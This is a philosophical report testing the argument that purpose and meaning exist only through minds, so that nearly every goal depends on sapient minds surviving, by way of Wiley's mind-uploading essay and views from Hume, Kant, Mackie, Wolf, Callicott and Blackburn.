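# Does every goal need thinking minds to survive? Purpose, meaning and a universe without sapience

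## The argument and the objection to it

Some views in ethics and metaethics (the study of what value and morality are) hold that purpose and meaning exist only because of minds. On these views, a planet has no purpose if nobody lives on it and nobody anywhere cares about it. Some writers conclude that nearly anyone who has a goal has a stake in the survival of thinking beings, and perhaps ought to put that survival ahead of other aims.

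The standard objection is that a goal can be about something with no minds in it. One example from writing on artificial intelligence is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical, highly capable agent whose only aim is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Its goal could be fully achieved in a universe where no minds remain.

Both the argument and the objection sound right at first. Much of the trouble is that "depends on minds" can describe several different relations between a mind and a goal.

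### Minds, goals and purposes

*Sapience* is the capacity for abstract thought, reflection and forming goals by reasoning. *Sentience* is the capacity to feel, especially pleasure and pain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw roughly this distinction in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* when discussing which beings count morally in their own right. A mouse can suffer, so it is sentient, but on the common view it is not sapient. The boundary is blurry, since the great apes may have some elements of sapience and human infants lack it. Philosophers dispute whether a being could be sapient without being sentient. A *mindless universe* is one with no sapient or sentient beings.

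A *final goal* is something wanted for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something wanted because it helps to achieve another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing tax returns, which people do to stay out of trouble. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom observes that humans usually want survival for its own sake, while an agent that gave its own survival no final value would still often want to survive in order to achieve its other goals.

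The word "purpose" also has two senses. The purpose of an action is what the agent is trying to bring about. The purpose of a thing is what somebody made it for or uses it for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example is a toaster, whose purpose exists in the designer's mind and not in the toaster, which will heat cloth as readily as bread. A user can also give a thing a purpose its maker never thought of, such as using a brick to prop a door open.

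According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last substantively revised in June 2026), most analytic philosophers think meaning in a person's life is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and is distinct from both happiness and moral rightness. A person plugged into a machine that supplied only pleasant experiences could be happy, but few philosophers would give that life as an example of a meaningful one. Having a purpose is not enough for a meaningful life either. In Indiana University's *Meaning, Purpose, & Belonging*, the writer recalls having been "for" selling electronics at Walmart and unloading trucks at Circuit City, jobs that were only very occasionally meaningful. The writer suggests that a purpose gives meaning when it connects to a description under which a person values herself.

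The discussion so far concerns single lives, but people who ask about the meaning of life often have something larger in mind. T. J. Mawson argues that they are asking several overlapping questions at once, about life's consequences, the purposes it serves and its significance in some greater scheme. James Tartaglia thinks the traditional question was always about the reason human beings exist. That is a question about the purpose of humanity as a whole.

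These distinctions matter because somebody could accept that all purposes of actions and things come from minds and still hold that a canyon would be worth having with no one to see it. Without them, it is easy to agree that a toaster's purpose comes from a mind and then feel committed to the same view of everything good or important.

### The argument in four steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

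1. Purpose and meaning exist only through minds.
2. So a universe without sapient minds has no purpose and no meaning.
3. So nearly every goal requires that sapient minds go on existing.
4. So the survival of sapient minds matters more than other goals, or has to come before them.

Strictly, only the first line is a premise, and the other three are meant to follow from it. But none of them follows without additional assumptions, so it is more useful to treat all four as premises and test each separately.

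The argument moves from minds in general in 1 to sapient minds in 2 without explaining why. A universe populated by mice contains minds, so the argument needs a reason to exclude mice. If minds give things their purposes, it is also unclear whether those purposes end when the minds die or whether a thing can keep the purpose somebody once gave it.

The move from 2 to 3 changes the subject from whether purpose exists in a universe to whether a goal can succeed there. A universe in which nobody wants anything might still be just as somebody once wanted it to be. The objection to 4 is that a prerequisite need not matter more than what it makes possible. For example, needing petrol to drive to the coast doesn't make petrol matter more than the sea.

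### Wiley's essay

Keith Wiley has probably given the fullest direct statement of the argument. He writes about mind uploading, the hoped-for transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer, and he wanted a grander reason to pursue it than longer lives for individuals. In *Mind Uploading and The Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Wiley (2015) argues that purpose in the universe comes from conscious minds, so humanity has to keep conscious minds in existence. Wiley (2018), published under the same title, is the longer text from which he cut that essay. It is the better version to argue with because it includes qualifications that the shorter one lacks. On his website, Wiley cautions that his older essays may no longer match his views.

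Wiley's first premise is that only consciousness grants or supports "metaphysical purpose", a reason for being that underlies the existence of an entity such as a person, a civilisation, a galaxy or the whole universe. A galaxy that is not itself conscious can still have a purpose through the experiences of conscious beings who live in it or whom it affects from afar. Without such beings, it has none. Wiley calls the premise axiomatic and supports it by citing Albert Camus's remark that nothing is worth anything except through consciousness, but Camus's agreement gives someone who rejects the premise no reason to accept it.

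The longer version responds to readers who doubt that the universe has a purpose. Wiley claims only that if there is some grand universal purpose, consciousness is a prerequisite for it. He doesn't say what the purpose is, or even that there must be one. In his view, people now can preserve consciousness and leave those questions to later generations.

This establishes a good deal from a modest assumption, but less than Wiley needs. The conditional can still be true if the universe has no purpose, but it then gives nobody a reason to do anything. Consciousness may also be needed only for a time. If the grand purpose were some great work that minds could finish and leave behind, consciousness would be necessary only until the work was complete. Wiley excludes this possibility by stipulating that purpose occurs only in the presence of conscious minds, so a finished work would no longer have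 a purpose once no one was around. Someone who cared about the work might reasonably answer that she had only wanted it finished.

Wiley also goes beyond the conditional claim that any purpose would need minds. In his introduction he proposes that preserving conscious minds is itself a partial form of metaphysical purpose, and later he calls maintaining purpose the highest priority of the universe. These claims are stronger because they are about a goal rather than a condition, and the conditional claim gives them no support.

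The rest of the essay is a fifteen-step argument, with four premises and eleven conclusions. The argument is roughly that intelligent species learn to run minds on computers before they learn to travel between stars, and that computerised minds would find such travel much easier. If technological species were common, some should therefore have reached Earth already. None has, so humanity is close to alone in the galaxy and almost solely responsible for consciousness there, and so for purpose. Avoiding extinction is then even more important than people usually suppose. Avoiding it over cosmic spans of time means spreading to other stars, and mind uploading is the way to do that.

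Wiley infers from the absence of visitors that *intelligence* is rare, then concludes that humanity is responsible for *consciousness*. This inference works only if consciousness is about as rare as intelligence. If fish are conscious, for example, the galaxy could be full of conscious life and still send no visitors. Wiley doesn't define consciousness, but he remarks that there was none "of the sort we are considering here" earlier in Earth's history, which suggests that he means something closer to sapience than to the bare capacity to feel.

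Whether purpose comes from sentience or sapience affects what has to survive. If it comes from sentience, human extinction would not end purpose as long as other animals lived on. The case for *human* survival would lose much of its special urgency, but the case for survival would widen to include every creature that can feel, since each helps to keep purpose in the world. If purpose comes from sapience, an Earth of elephants and crows would be about as purposeless as the Moon (setting aside whatever sapience those animals have), while a civilisation of brilliant reasoners who felt nothing would fully preserve purpose. Many people would probably find both results odd. The four-step argument is about sapience, so its defenders have to accept these results or explain them away.

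Wiley also addresses a problem that most appeals to survival leave out. He accepts, for the sake of argument, the conventional cosmological picture, in which conscious life will one day end whatever anybody does. If purpose comes from consciousness, the universe seems to lose its purpose when the last conscious being dies. Wiley borrows an attitude from Camus, who recommended admitting that life has no ultimate meaning and refusing to despair about it, and he urges humanity to keep consciousness going for as long as physics allows. He then concedes that he has "not really resolved the problem" and leaves it to future thinkers.

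This concession weakens Wiley's argument. If purpose has to be eternal to be worth having, no amount of survival will secure it. If it doesn't, then the purpose in people's lives now is already real, and extinction would end it without showing that it had never existed. To conclude that survival is overridingly important, Wiley has to add that more purpose, lasting longer and spread more widely, is better than less. He plainly believes this, since he writes that purpose should be realised to an ever greater extent. But this claim about value isn't part of his first premise, and a person could accept that all purpose comes from minds without thinking that the universe ought to have as much of it as possible.

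### Three ways a goal can need a mind

Wiley sometimes says that purpose requires consciousness and sometimes that preserving consciousness enables all other desires and actions. These are different relations, and premise 3 conflates them. Suppose someone has a goal at one time, *t*₁, that concerns how things are at a later time, *t*₂.

Every goal needs a *holder*. Suppose a woman plants an oak and wants it to be standing in three hundred years. This is her goal only if she exists and wants it, so holding the goal requires a mind at *t*₁, when she plants the tree. She will have died long before *t*₂, three hundred years later, but the oak may still be standing.

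Many goals need minds as *means*. Someone who wants the vegetable beds free of weeds in August has to do some weeding in June and July, or find somebody who will. Pursuing such a goal requires minds at various times between *t*₁ and *t*₂, for as long as there is work left that only something with a mind could do.

Some goals have minds in their *content*. If a father wants his daughter to grow up to enjoy reading, his goal can't be fulfilled unless she has a mind at *t*₂, whatever method is used to pursue it.

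According to premise 3, nearly every goal requires that sapient minds continue to exist. On the holder reading, nearly every goal does require a sapient mind, at least among goals that somebody forms by reasoning. But this doesn't show that sapient minds must continue to exist, because the mind that the goal requires is the one that already has it. The woman with the oak might also hope that people will still care about oaks in three hundred years, but that is a second goal, one that is about minds, and she could want the tree without it.

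On the means reading, premise 3 is true of a great many goals because, as Bostrom explains, an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by staying around. Even so, he thinks that for agents able to copy themselves, continuity of goals can matter more than any individual's survival, since whoever has the goal later will work for it. *There is only one goal or drive only self perpetuation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the blunter claim that any organism which doesn't put self-perpetuation above all else will disappear before it can achieve anything else. This has some merit as an account of why living things behave as they do, but it is too strong as a general claim about goals, since people sometimes die for a cause that succeeds. Survival as a means also matters only as far as it helps achieve the goal, so it is no longer needed once the work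 is done or a mindless process can finish it.

The content reading gives the argument the strict and lasting requirement it needs. Love, friendship, justice, knowledge and the relief of suffering all involve minds, and perhaps most of what people care about does too. The difficulty is with "nearly every", since the oak and the paperclips are exceptions. Premise 3 may well be true if it is about the goals human beings happen to have, but if it is about every goal an agent could have, a list of human concerns is a small and unrepresentative sample.

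So the premise is most persuasive when it combines "nearly every goal" from the holder reading with "go on existing" from the content reading, but neither reading supports both phrases. This doesn't defeat the argument. A weaker version might still support a good deal of concern for survival, and the other premises need to be tested separately.

The report next discusses premise 1, on which projectivists and value realists disagree. Projectivists take value and purpose to be attitudes of minds that people speak of as features of things, while value realists hold that some things are good whatever any mind thinks or feels about them. Two parts on premise 2 follow, one on whether people alive now can value a universe that contains no one, the other on thought experiments about worlds without minds. The report tests premise 3 against goals that can be fulfilled with no mind left, such as the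 paperclip maximiser's. For the same premise, it also considers whether reason requires an agent to value minds, because if it does, a fully rational agent could not be indifferent to them in the way the objection supposes. The part on whether survival should come first covers premise 4.

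## Whether purpose and meaning come from minds

Wiley calls it an axiom that purpose and meaning exist only through minds (premise 1). Other philosophers have argued for similar claims, and their reasons differ enough that a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

### Hume's circle and James's material world

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that a circle's beauty is an effect the figure has on a mind with a certain make-up. Euclid worked out the circle's geometrical properties without mentioning its beauty, Hume thinks, because nobody can find beauty by studying the line or its distance from the centre. Similarly, an architect can point to a pillar's cornice, frieze and shaft but not to its elegance, because the pillar is only a shape with certain dimensions until there is a spectator who can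 respond to the whole.

Hume thinks wrongness works the same way. In a case of ingratitude, one person does another a kindness and gets ill will in return. Ill will by itself isn't always a crime. The contrast between the kindness and the response can't be the crime either, because a man who repays an injury with kindness produces the same contrast and deserves praise. Hume also compares Nero, who murdered his mother, with a sapling that overshadows and kills the tree it grew from. He says the relations between offspring and parent are the same in both cases, yet nobody blames the sapling. He concludes that wrongness comes from the disapproval people feel when they consider the whole case. In his view, people use reason to discover how things are, and taste then adds something of its own, "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment".

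The Nero comparison is weak because Nero knew what he was doing and the sapling didn't, so a critic can say that the relations differ after all. The circle example is harder to answer, but it may not establish as much as the survival argument needs. We usually say that a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red to someone who opened the door. By the same reasoning, a circle could be beautiful in an empty universe because it would please a spectator if there were one. Hume writes as if there is no beauty until a spectator appears, but everything he points out about Euclid fits this weaker claim just as well, and it allows beauty to remain after the people who enjoy it are gone.

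Hume has a more direct argument about purposes in the ordinary sense. If you ask a man why he exercises, he'll say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he'll say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Hume thinks reasons have to stop somewhere and always stop at something people want or feel. This is also why he denied that reason alone could set anyone's ultimate ends. If he is right, anything that looked like a purpose in a world without minds would be just a series of causes, because nobody would want the result.

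In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address he gave at Yale in 1891, William James imagines a world that has always existed and contains only physical and chemical facts, with no God and no interested onlooker. He thinks it makes no sense to call one state of that world better than another. One physical fact might be good for producing another, but nothing in that world demands the second fact either. James also excludes the preferences of the philosopher imagining this world, who is a mind and so isn't part of it.

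James then adds one sentient being. Whatever this being feels to be good is good, and it is good without qualification because nobody else exists who could disagree. James thinks it would be absurd to ask whether the being's judgements are true, since truth requires a standard outside the judge. If a second being is added and the two ignore each other, the world contains twice as much value but no single answer about what is better. Obligation arises in the same way. Every demand that a creature actually makes creates some obligation to satisfy it, and James recognises no other source of obligation.

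James is convincing that demands need somebody to make them. But value realists don't think goodness consists in anybody's demands, and James thinks it does mostly because he can't see where else goodness could be. Others have imagined empty worlds and reached the opposite conclusion, most famously G. E. Moore, who compared a beautiful one with an ugly one.

James requires only sentience, so a single mouse that disliked the cold would seem enough to bring good and bad into his world. Premise 2 therefore still lacks a reason to exclude mice.

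### Kant on what creation is for

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), wrote that without human beings, or rational beings of some kind, the whole creation would be "a mere waste, in vain, and without final purpose". He defines a final purpose as one that doesn't depend on any further purpose, and he finds none in nature. He notes that the relations between living things can be read in two ways. Plants feed grazing animals, which feed predators, and people make use of them all, so people can seem to be the purpose of the whole arrangement. On the other reading, which Kant takes from Linnaeus, grazers keep down the plants, predators the grazers, and people the predators, which makes people one more means of preserving a balance.

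Kant argues that a good will gives a person absolute worth. A good will is a matter of how she acts, and on what principles, when she acts freely. He considers and rejects the idea, which a follower of Hume might expect, that what creation lacks without people is an audience. If the world had no final purpose, he argues, somebody's knowing about it would give it no worth. He also rejects pleasure and happiness as the source of this worth, since wanting to be happy doesn't explain why there should be people.

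For Hume, minds give a world value by responding to it, while for Kant, rational beings are what the world would be *for*. Of the ways described earlier that a goal can need a mind, Hume's view makes minds the holders of purposes, and Kant's makes them part of what those purposes are about. Kant's view suits the four-step argument much better because its focus on reason gives grounds for singling out sapient minds, and because it makes those minds part of the world's purpose.

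It also has drawbacks. Kant says that a talented and useful man who lacks a good will is a contemptible object, so the survival of clever beings who never acted well would presumably not give creation a final purpose. Kant also says that if blind mechanism explains everything in nature, nobody can sensibly ask what things exist for, and that the question becomes unavoidable only once we suppose an intelligent cause. Someone who thinks that nobody made the universe can therefore accept most of what Kant says about final purposes and still deny that the universe could have one.

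### Value realism and the argument from queerness

A value realist can agree that people give toasters their purposes and still say that slavery was bad in societies where everyone approved of it. Much of realism's appeal comes from cases like this, because people seem able to be wrong about what matters, both individually and collectively. It is hard to see what they would be wrong about if things mattered only because people cared about them.

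Realism doesn't by itself say that an empty universe contains anything good. A realist might think that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, in which case a world without feeling creatures has no value, although nobody's opinion makes this so. Other realists are more generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which every region of space, or at least every star, has some positive value. If space is infinite, there is already an infinite amount of value and nothing anybody does can add to it. Quentin Smith, who worked this out, took it as an argument that human lives can't matter. (Many readers will probably take it as a reason to doubt that stars are good in themselves.)

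The best-known argument against realism is in J. L. Mackie's *Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie argued that there are no objective values, and *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* points out that he used "value" to cover far more than morality. His thesis is therefore broad enough to bear on premise 1. He called his argument the argument from queerness because objective values, if they existed, would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe".

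*The Argument from Queerness*, a survey of the debate, separates several complaints that Mackie ran together:

- Objective values would exist independently of anyone's attitudes, yet merely recognising one would motivate a person to act. Nothing else that is independent of our attitudes does that.
- They would give everyone reasons to act, whatever anyone happened to want.
- They would depend on the ordinary facts, so that two acts couldn't differ in rightness without differing in some other way, and yet the ordinary facts wouldn't logically entail them.
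- Nobody could know about them without a special faculty of moral intuition, which people don't appear to have.

The objection is that science apparently has no place for facts about what people should do. Strangeness alone wouldn't be a problem, since quarks and black holes are strange too, and science has a place for them.

The most interesting reply to Mackie is that some reasons for belief also seem to hold regardless of desire. Believing a contradiction is a mistake, even for somebody who wants to believe one. If such reasons exist, then the kind of thing Mackie found too strange to exist does exist. This seems to block any quick dismissal of objective reasons, but it doesn't help a realist much, because norms of consistency don't settle whether a canyon or a friendship is worth having. Realists can also argue that value is less closely tied to motivation by pointing to the amoralist,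 who apparently knows what is right and doesn't care. Or they can identify goodness with some natural property, as chemists identify water with H₂O, though critics object that a natural property wouldn't bind anyone in the way that value is supposed to.

John McDowell's reply uses the comparison with colour. For something to be valuable might just be for it to strike competent judges as valuable in good conditions, in which case value would be real but dependent on minds. In *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, David Wiggins (2005) defends objectivity and concludes from Mackie's difficulties that philosophers should look harder at the resources ethical thinking already has.

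Mackie also had to explain why values seem to exist outside our minds if they don't. *Patterns of objectification* draws attention to this less famous part of his case, which appeals to our tendency to "read our feelings into their objects". Mackie took this idea, known as projectivism, from Hume. Some writers add that our ancestors did better by believing in objective morality, whether or not it was true. That evolutionary story alone can't settle whether morality is objective, because a useful belief can also be true, as our ancestors' belief in cliffs was.

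If the argument from queerness succeeds completely, it supports premise 1, because value then consists only of aims and concerns, which only minds have. But it gives the survival argument less support. If there are no objective values, adding minds to an empty universe adds *valuing* but nothing that makes the valuing correct. Mackie compared a world with objective values to one without them and thought that people might go on caring about things in just the same way in both. The difference was that in the first, something "backs up and validates" some of their concern. Someone who accepts premise 1 for Mackie's reasons can still want minds to survive, but she can't say that the universe would be objectively worse without them.

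### Purposes that owe nothing to us

Many theists accept premise 1 but deny that it bears on human survival. On the oldest God-centred view, a life has meaning to the degree that it helps to carry out God's plan. Purpose then comes from a mind, as the premise requires, but one that existed before us and will outlast us. If humanity died out, the planets would still serve whatever purpose God gave them. Human survival would matter if the plan called for it, but the plan might instead include our extinction. James left room for a view like this. In *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics*, Michael Slater shows that James's 1891 address gives both a defence of a naturalistic basis for morality and a practical argument for religious faith. James thought that if God exists, God's demands count for most because they are the greatest, and they bind people for the same reason that anybody's demands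 do.

The usual objections to this are old. Kurt Baier thought it degrading for a person to have been made for someone else's ends. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises another problem. If God chose a purpose because it was good, its goodness didn't come from God's choosing it, and if God had no such reason, it isn't obvious why the purpose should matter to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the lives of Einstein, Mandela and Picasso seem meaningful even if there is no God, and that many religious philosophers now concede this but tend to say that God would make *more* meaning possible.

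Philip Goff's *Why?* (2023) defends a purpose for the universe without the traditional God. Goff relies on fine-tuning, the fact that several constants of physics lie in the narrow ranges that permit life. According to Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose*, the energy of empty space would blow the universe apart before planets formed if it exceeded about 10⁻¹²² units, and the physicist Luke Barnes puts the odds of a universe fine-tuned for life at 1 in 10¹³⁵. Goff infers that some of the constants have the values they do *because* they allow a universe that contains things of value. He also finds the argument from suffering compelling, but he explains in Aeon's *Why our universe can have cosmic purpose without God* that it counts only against a creator who is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, so the universe could still be aimed at life with a lesser creator or none.

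The odds are less solid than they sound, since it isn't clear how to assign probabilities to the constants when we can observe only one universe. A large enough collection of universes with different constants would also make a life-friendly one unsurprising. But if Goff is right, whether he contradicts premise 1 depends on what does the aiming. He discusses the possibility that the laws of nature are themselves directed towards goals, which would be purpose without a mind behind it. He favours the view that the universe is conscious, in which case purpose still comes from a mind. On either view, the goodness of life can help explain the constants only if it is already true that life would be good before any living thing has an opinion about it. This looks like value realism, and it conflicts with the part of premise 1 that says things matter only because minds care about them.

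Tim Mulgan, in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), argues that there is a cosmic purpose and that human beings are no part of it. Goff, who recommended the book to Five Books, says that Mulgan sees human beings as an accidental by-product on the way to some greater form of life and intelligence. Mulgan thinks this would explain why people suffer so much, since the purpose isn't about them. His view is a problem for anyone arguing from cosmic purpose to human survival, because the universe would exist for minds other than ours. Goff doesn't think anyone needs a cosmic purpose to live well. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Why the Purpose of the Universe*, he says that many people live meaningful lives without thinking about it.

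Biology offers a counterexample. A heart is for pumping blood, and a heart that can't pump is defective, though nobody intended hearts to do anything. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, the part of the *Critique* on purposes in nature, Kant observed that one can ask what an organism is for but can't easily ask this of water or soil. He considered the idea that all animals descend from a common ancestor, but thought it only postponed the question of how that ancestor came to be so well organised. He argued that human beings have to think of organisms *as if* an intelligence had designed them, because of how human understanding works.

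Natural selection supplies an explanation that Kant didn't have. In "Functions" (1973), Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump and also make noise, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is the function and the noise isn't. This account doesn't require a mind. John Searle has objected that nature contains only causes and effects, and that people call pumping a function because they already value survival. On his view, functions would depend on minds. But people who want malaria eradicated still say that parts of the parasite have functions, which is a problem for his view.

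If Wright is correct, premise 1 is false as it stands, because a planet of bacteria would be full of purposes. A defender can fairly reply that she meant aims, the kind of purpose an agent has in acting, and that a bacterium's whip-like tail gives nobody a reason to care about it. This reply answers the objection but makes half of the premise close to true by definition, since an aim is something an agent has. The argument then depends on the rest of the premise, about meaning and what matters.

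### Whether wanting is enough

Richard Taylor argued in *Good and Evil* (1970) that the meaning of a life comes from within, from a person's own will to do what she is doing. He used the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever and watch it roll back down each time. Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put something in him that makes him want to roll stones. Sisyphus accomplishes no more than before, but now he spends eternity doing what he most wants to do. Taylor also imagined that the stones stay at the top and become a beautiful temple. He thought Sisyphus would have nothing left but boredom once the temple was finished.

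This is *subjectivism* about meaning in life, and it has support beyond the example of Sisyphus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the ideas that a meaningful life is one in which a person is true to herself, that meaning often comes from being absorbed in an activity, and that meaning is what gets a particular person out of bed. All three seem to depend on what somebody cares about. Subjectivists also tend to share Mackie's suspicion of the alternatives.

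Critics of this view offer deliberately silly projects as counterexamples. In one example, a man devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Susan Wolf's examples include becoming very good at long-distance spitting and collecting a big ball of string. If wanting something were enough, complete success at any of these projects would make a life meaningful, and most people don't believe it would. Some subjectivists accept that it would. Others say that only certain desires count, such as those central to a person's identity, but a sufficiently devoted string collector could have such a desire too.

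Wolf holds that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Taylor's contented Sisyphus meets only the first condition, because he loves work that isn't worth loving. A charity worker who does a great deal of good but is bored by it meets only the second. Taylor could ask who is missing out, since Sisyphus has no complaints. But an injection could remove his complaints while changing nothing else, which seems to be a reason not to treat their absence as decisive.

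"Exist only through minds" could mean that meaning requires a mind or that its worth comes from one. Under Wolf's formula, a meaningful life requires a mind, because somebody has to be attracted to something, but its worth does not come from the mind. Premise 1 sounds plausible partly because the first claim is so hard to dispute, but Wiley needs the second as well.

James thought a mind could make something matter merely by wanting it, at least if it were alone in its universe. But people rarely experience wanting that way. A woman deciding whether to become a doctor thinks about patients, and if she consults her own desires, it is usually to find out whether she would be good at the job or could stand the hours. Wiggins made a related point against subjectivism when he wrote that the will "craves objective reasons" and often couldn't go forward unless it thought it had them.

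Projectivists answer that wanting a thing doesn't make it matter, and that one can say this without becoming a realist. Simon Blackburn has developed this answer furthest. Projectivists separate what causes people to value things from the reasons people have for valuing them. Upbringing and a capacity for sympathy lead people to object to cruelty, but their reason for objecting is the harm to the victim, and few would say that cruelty would be fine if everybody came to enjoy it. On the projectivist account, that refusal expresses the attitude they have now, applied to an imagined case. A projectivist can call the contented Sisyphus's life a waste on the same basis.

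Sisyphus can disagree just as sincerely, and the projectivist cannot appeal to a fact about value that is independent of everyone's attitudes. She can only say more about stones and about what else he might have done with eternity. Realists find this intolerable. Projectivists usually reply that ethical arguments have always worked this way, and that nobody has explained what the extra fact would add. It is hard to see a neutral way to settle this. But if the projectivist's answer is at least coherent, a person can believe that all valuing comes from minds without believing that things matter only while somebody wants them to.

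That leaves premise 1 in two parts. One is about purposes in the sense of aims, and the other is about value and meaning.

| View | Do aims need a mind? | Do value and meaning come from minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Yes, because every series of reasons ends in a feeling | Yes, and on his own wording they need a spectator |
| James | Yes | Yes, from any creature that can feel |
| Kant | Yes | Absolute worth comes from the good will of rational beings, and not from anyone's liking the world |
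| Mackie | Yes | Valuing does, and there is no objective value for it to track |
| Value realism | Usually yes | No, though for some realists only experiences are good |
| Traditional theism | Yes | Often yes, but from God's mind |
| Goff | Only if the universe or a designer has a mind | No |
| Taylor | Yes | Yes, from each person's own will |
| Wolf | Yes | A meaningful life needs a mind, but the worth of what it is about doesn't come from wanting it |
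| Projectivism | Yes | Valuing does, but this needn't mean that things stop mattering when minds stop |

Philosophers almost all agree that aims come from minds, but this does little to support the survival argument, since an agent can aim at something that will outlast every agent. On value and meaning, the philosophers who most support premise 1 mostly require feeling rather than sapience. Kant is the exception, but a species could meet every requirement of sapience and still lack the good will that he thought gave creation its point.

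## Whether we can value a universe that contains no one

Even if all value comes from valuers (premise 1), a valuer could value a universe that contains none, just as a photographer can take a picture of an empty beach. So premise 2, that a universe without sapient minds has no purpose and no meaning, doesn't follow from premise 1 as directly as it seems to.

Philosophers call a complete way things could have gone a *possible world*. Suppose that some thing, *x*, exists in a possible world *w*. The claim that value depends on valuers could mean either of these:

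- *Local dependence*: *x* has value in *w* only if someone in *w* values *x*.
- *Dependence on a judge*: *x* has value in *w* only if someone in the actual world values *x* as it is in *w*.

Local dependence directly implies premise 2, but dependence on a judge doesn't, because people in the actual world can favor or oppose a world with nobody in it. Likewise, someone alive today can have a view about how things should be in ten million years. Both views make value depend entirely on minds, so someone can accept a strong form of premise 1 and still need an argument for premise 2. Wiley assumes local dependence when he stipulates that purpose occurs only in the presence of conscious minds, and Hume's remark about gilding and staining objects suggests it too.

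Much of the useful work on this comes from environmental philosophers. Many of them doubted that nature has a value nobody gave it, but still wanted to say that a forest matters for its own sake.

### Callicott on the source of value and the thing valued

J. Baird Callicott, an American environmental philosopher, firmly accepts premise 1. In a 1980 passage reprinted in *J. Baird Callicott on Value* (2008), he says that there can be no value apart from an evaluator. But he draws a distinction he calls crucial: even if a thing has value only because somebody values it, that person may value it for itself. Most parents value their children this way, whereas people value money for what it buys. Callicott thinks people can value land for itself too.

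The *source* of value is whoever does the valuing, and the *object* is whatever they value. A projectivist can say that the source is always a mind, even though the object is sometimes something without a mind, such as a river.

In *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995), Callicott treats "value" as primarily a verb, with the noun derived from it. Valuing, like desiring, always has an object, whereas a mood such as depression needn't be about anything. The object can be whatever a person has good reasons to value, including a species, an ocean or the atmosphere. His example is Edwin Pister, a Californian fishery biologist. When farm businesses were pumping away the groundwater that the Devil's Hole pupfish depended on, Pister helped take the case to the United States Supreme Court, and won. People kept asking him what good the fish was, and he eventually learned to reply, "What good are you?"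 Most people who hear that question realise they believe they would still matter if they were no use to anybody.

None of this settles the question about empty worlds. Callicott also writes that if there were no valuing subjects, nothing would be valuable, which sounds like local dependence. His own comparison with desire suggests that he didn't need to make so strong a claim, because people can desire things that contain no one who desires anything. A man with noisy neighbours, for example, can desire an empty flat upstairs.

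Holmes Rolston, who believes that nature had value before people arrived, attacks Callicott's view here. In *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, Rolston (1994) asks what a projectivist should say about the Grand Canyon before it had visitors, or about trilobites, sea animals that died out long before people existed. She might say that they were *able* to be valued, if valuers ever came along. Rolston finds this disappointing because it gives the trilobites only potential value, which people "ignite" when they arrive, without changing anything in the trilobites. He concludes that the projectivist talks of placing value in natural objects but never really locates any there.

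He is right that nothing in the trilobite changes. But he also assumes that if the valuing happens now, the value must start now, and a projectivist can reject that.

Rolston instead counts every organism as a valuer, because even a plant repairs its injuries and defends its life. On this view, a mindless universe would still contain value as long as it had plants or bacteria. But Callicott points out that if only lifeless things like stars and rocks were left, Rolston would have no valuers either.

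### The Routleys on valuers and their interests

Premise 2 gets some of its appeal from the thought that a canyon nobody will ever see does nobody any good. In 1979 Richard and Val Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, set out the reasoning that they believed lay behind thoughts of this kind. They hadn't found anyone who stated it in full. It runs:

- What valuers prefer determines what is valuable.
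- The valuers' interests determine what they prefer.
- The valuers are human beings (or, in another version, persons).
- So human interests (or the interests of persons) determine what is valuable.

The Routleys think the argument is valid but that its claim about interests is false. They also refine the claim about preferences, because a person can prefer something she ranks as less valuable. They compare the argument with a familiar one for egoism, according to which people always act on their own preferences, those preferences always reflect self-interest, and so everybody is selfish. Most philosophers think that argument fails because a person's preferences need not be about herself. Similarly, a group can do all the ranking without ranking everything in its own favour.

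Their example is an environmentalist who works to protect a wilderness he never expects to see. He is a counterexample to the conclusion if "interest" has its usual meaning of advantage. Someone could insist that he still has an interest in knowing that the wilderness exists, but then "interest" covers anything a person values, and the conclusion becomes the platitude that valuers' values determine values.

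People who accept the argument tend to think that the only alternative is value that is independent of all valuers, which they find mystical. Routley and Routley reply that this is a false choice, since something can be valuable in itself without its value being independent of all valuing. In a footnote they add that the valuers in their analysis are ideal ones who need not exist. This is harder to accept, because imaginary valuers have only the preferences that somebody specifies for them, and it is unclear what makes one specification better than another.

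Wiley makes a similar mistake when he says that an unconscious galaxy can have a purpose only through somebody's experiences. Somebody could care about a galaxy that never affects anybody's experience. Nothing can benefit anyone in a universe that contains no one, but this shows only that nothing there is useful.

### Blackburn on "it wouldn't matter if no one cared"

Critics often say that, on the projectivist view, nothing would matter if no one cared. Simon Blackburn replies by asking what sort of claim this is.

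The claim that nothing matters if nobody cares about it might be about the origins of valuing. It would then mean that without creatures who have attitudes, there would be no approving or disapproving. Projectivists accept this, but it doesn't settle what anyone should think of a world without such creatures. Or the claim might be an evaluation, a judgment that things are unimportant in any situation where nobody cares about them. According to projectivism, an evaluation expresses an attitude, so a person who sincerely makes this judgment is expressing indifference to whatever nobody cares about. A projectivist need not be indifferent to such things, and one who isn't should say that the claim, read as an evaluation, is false.

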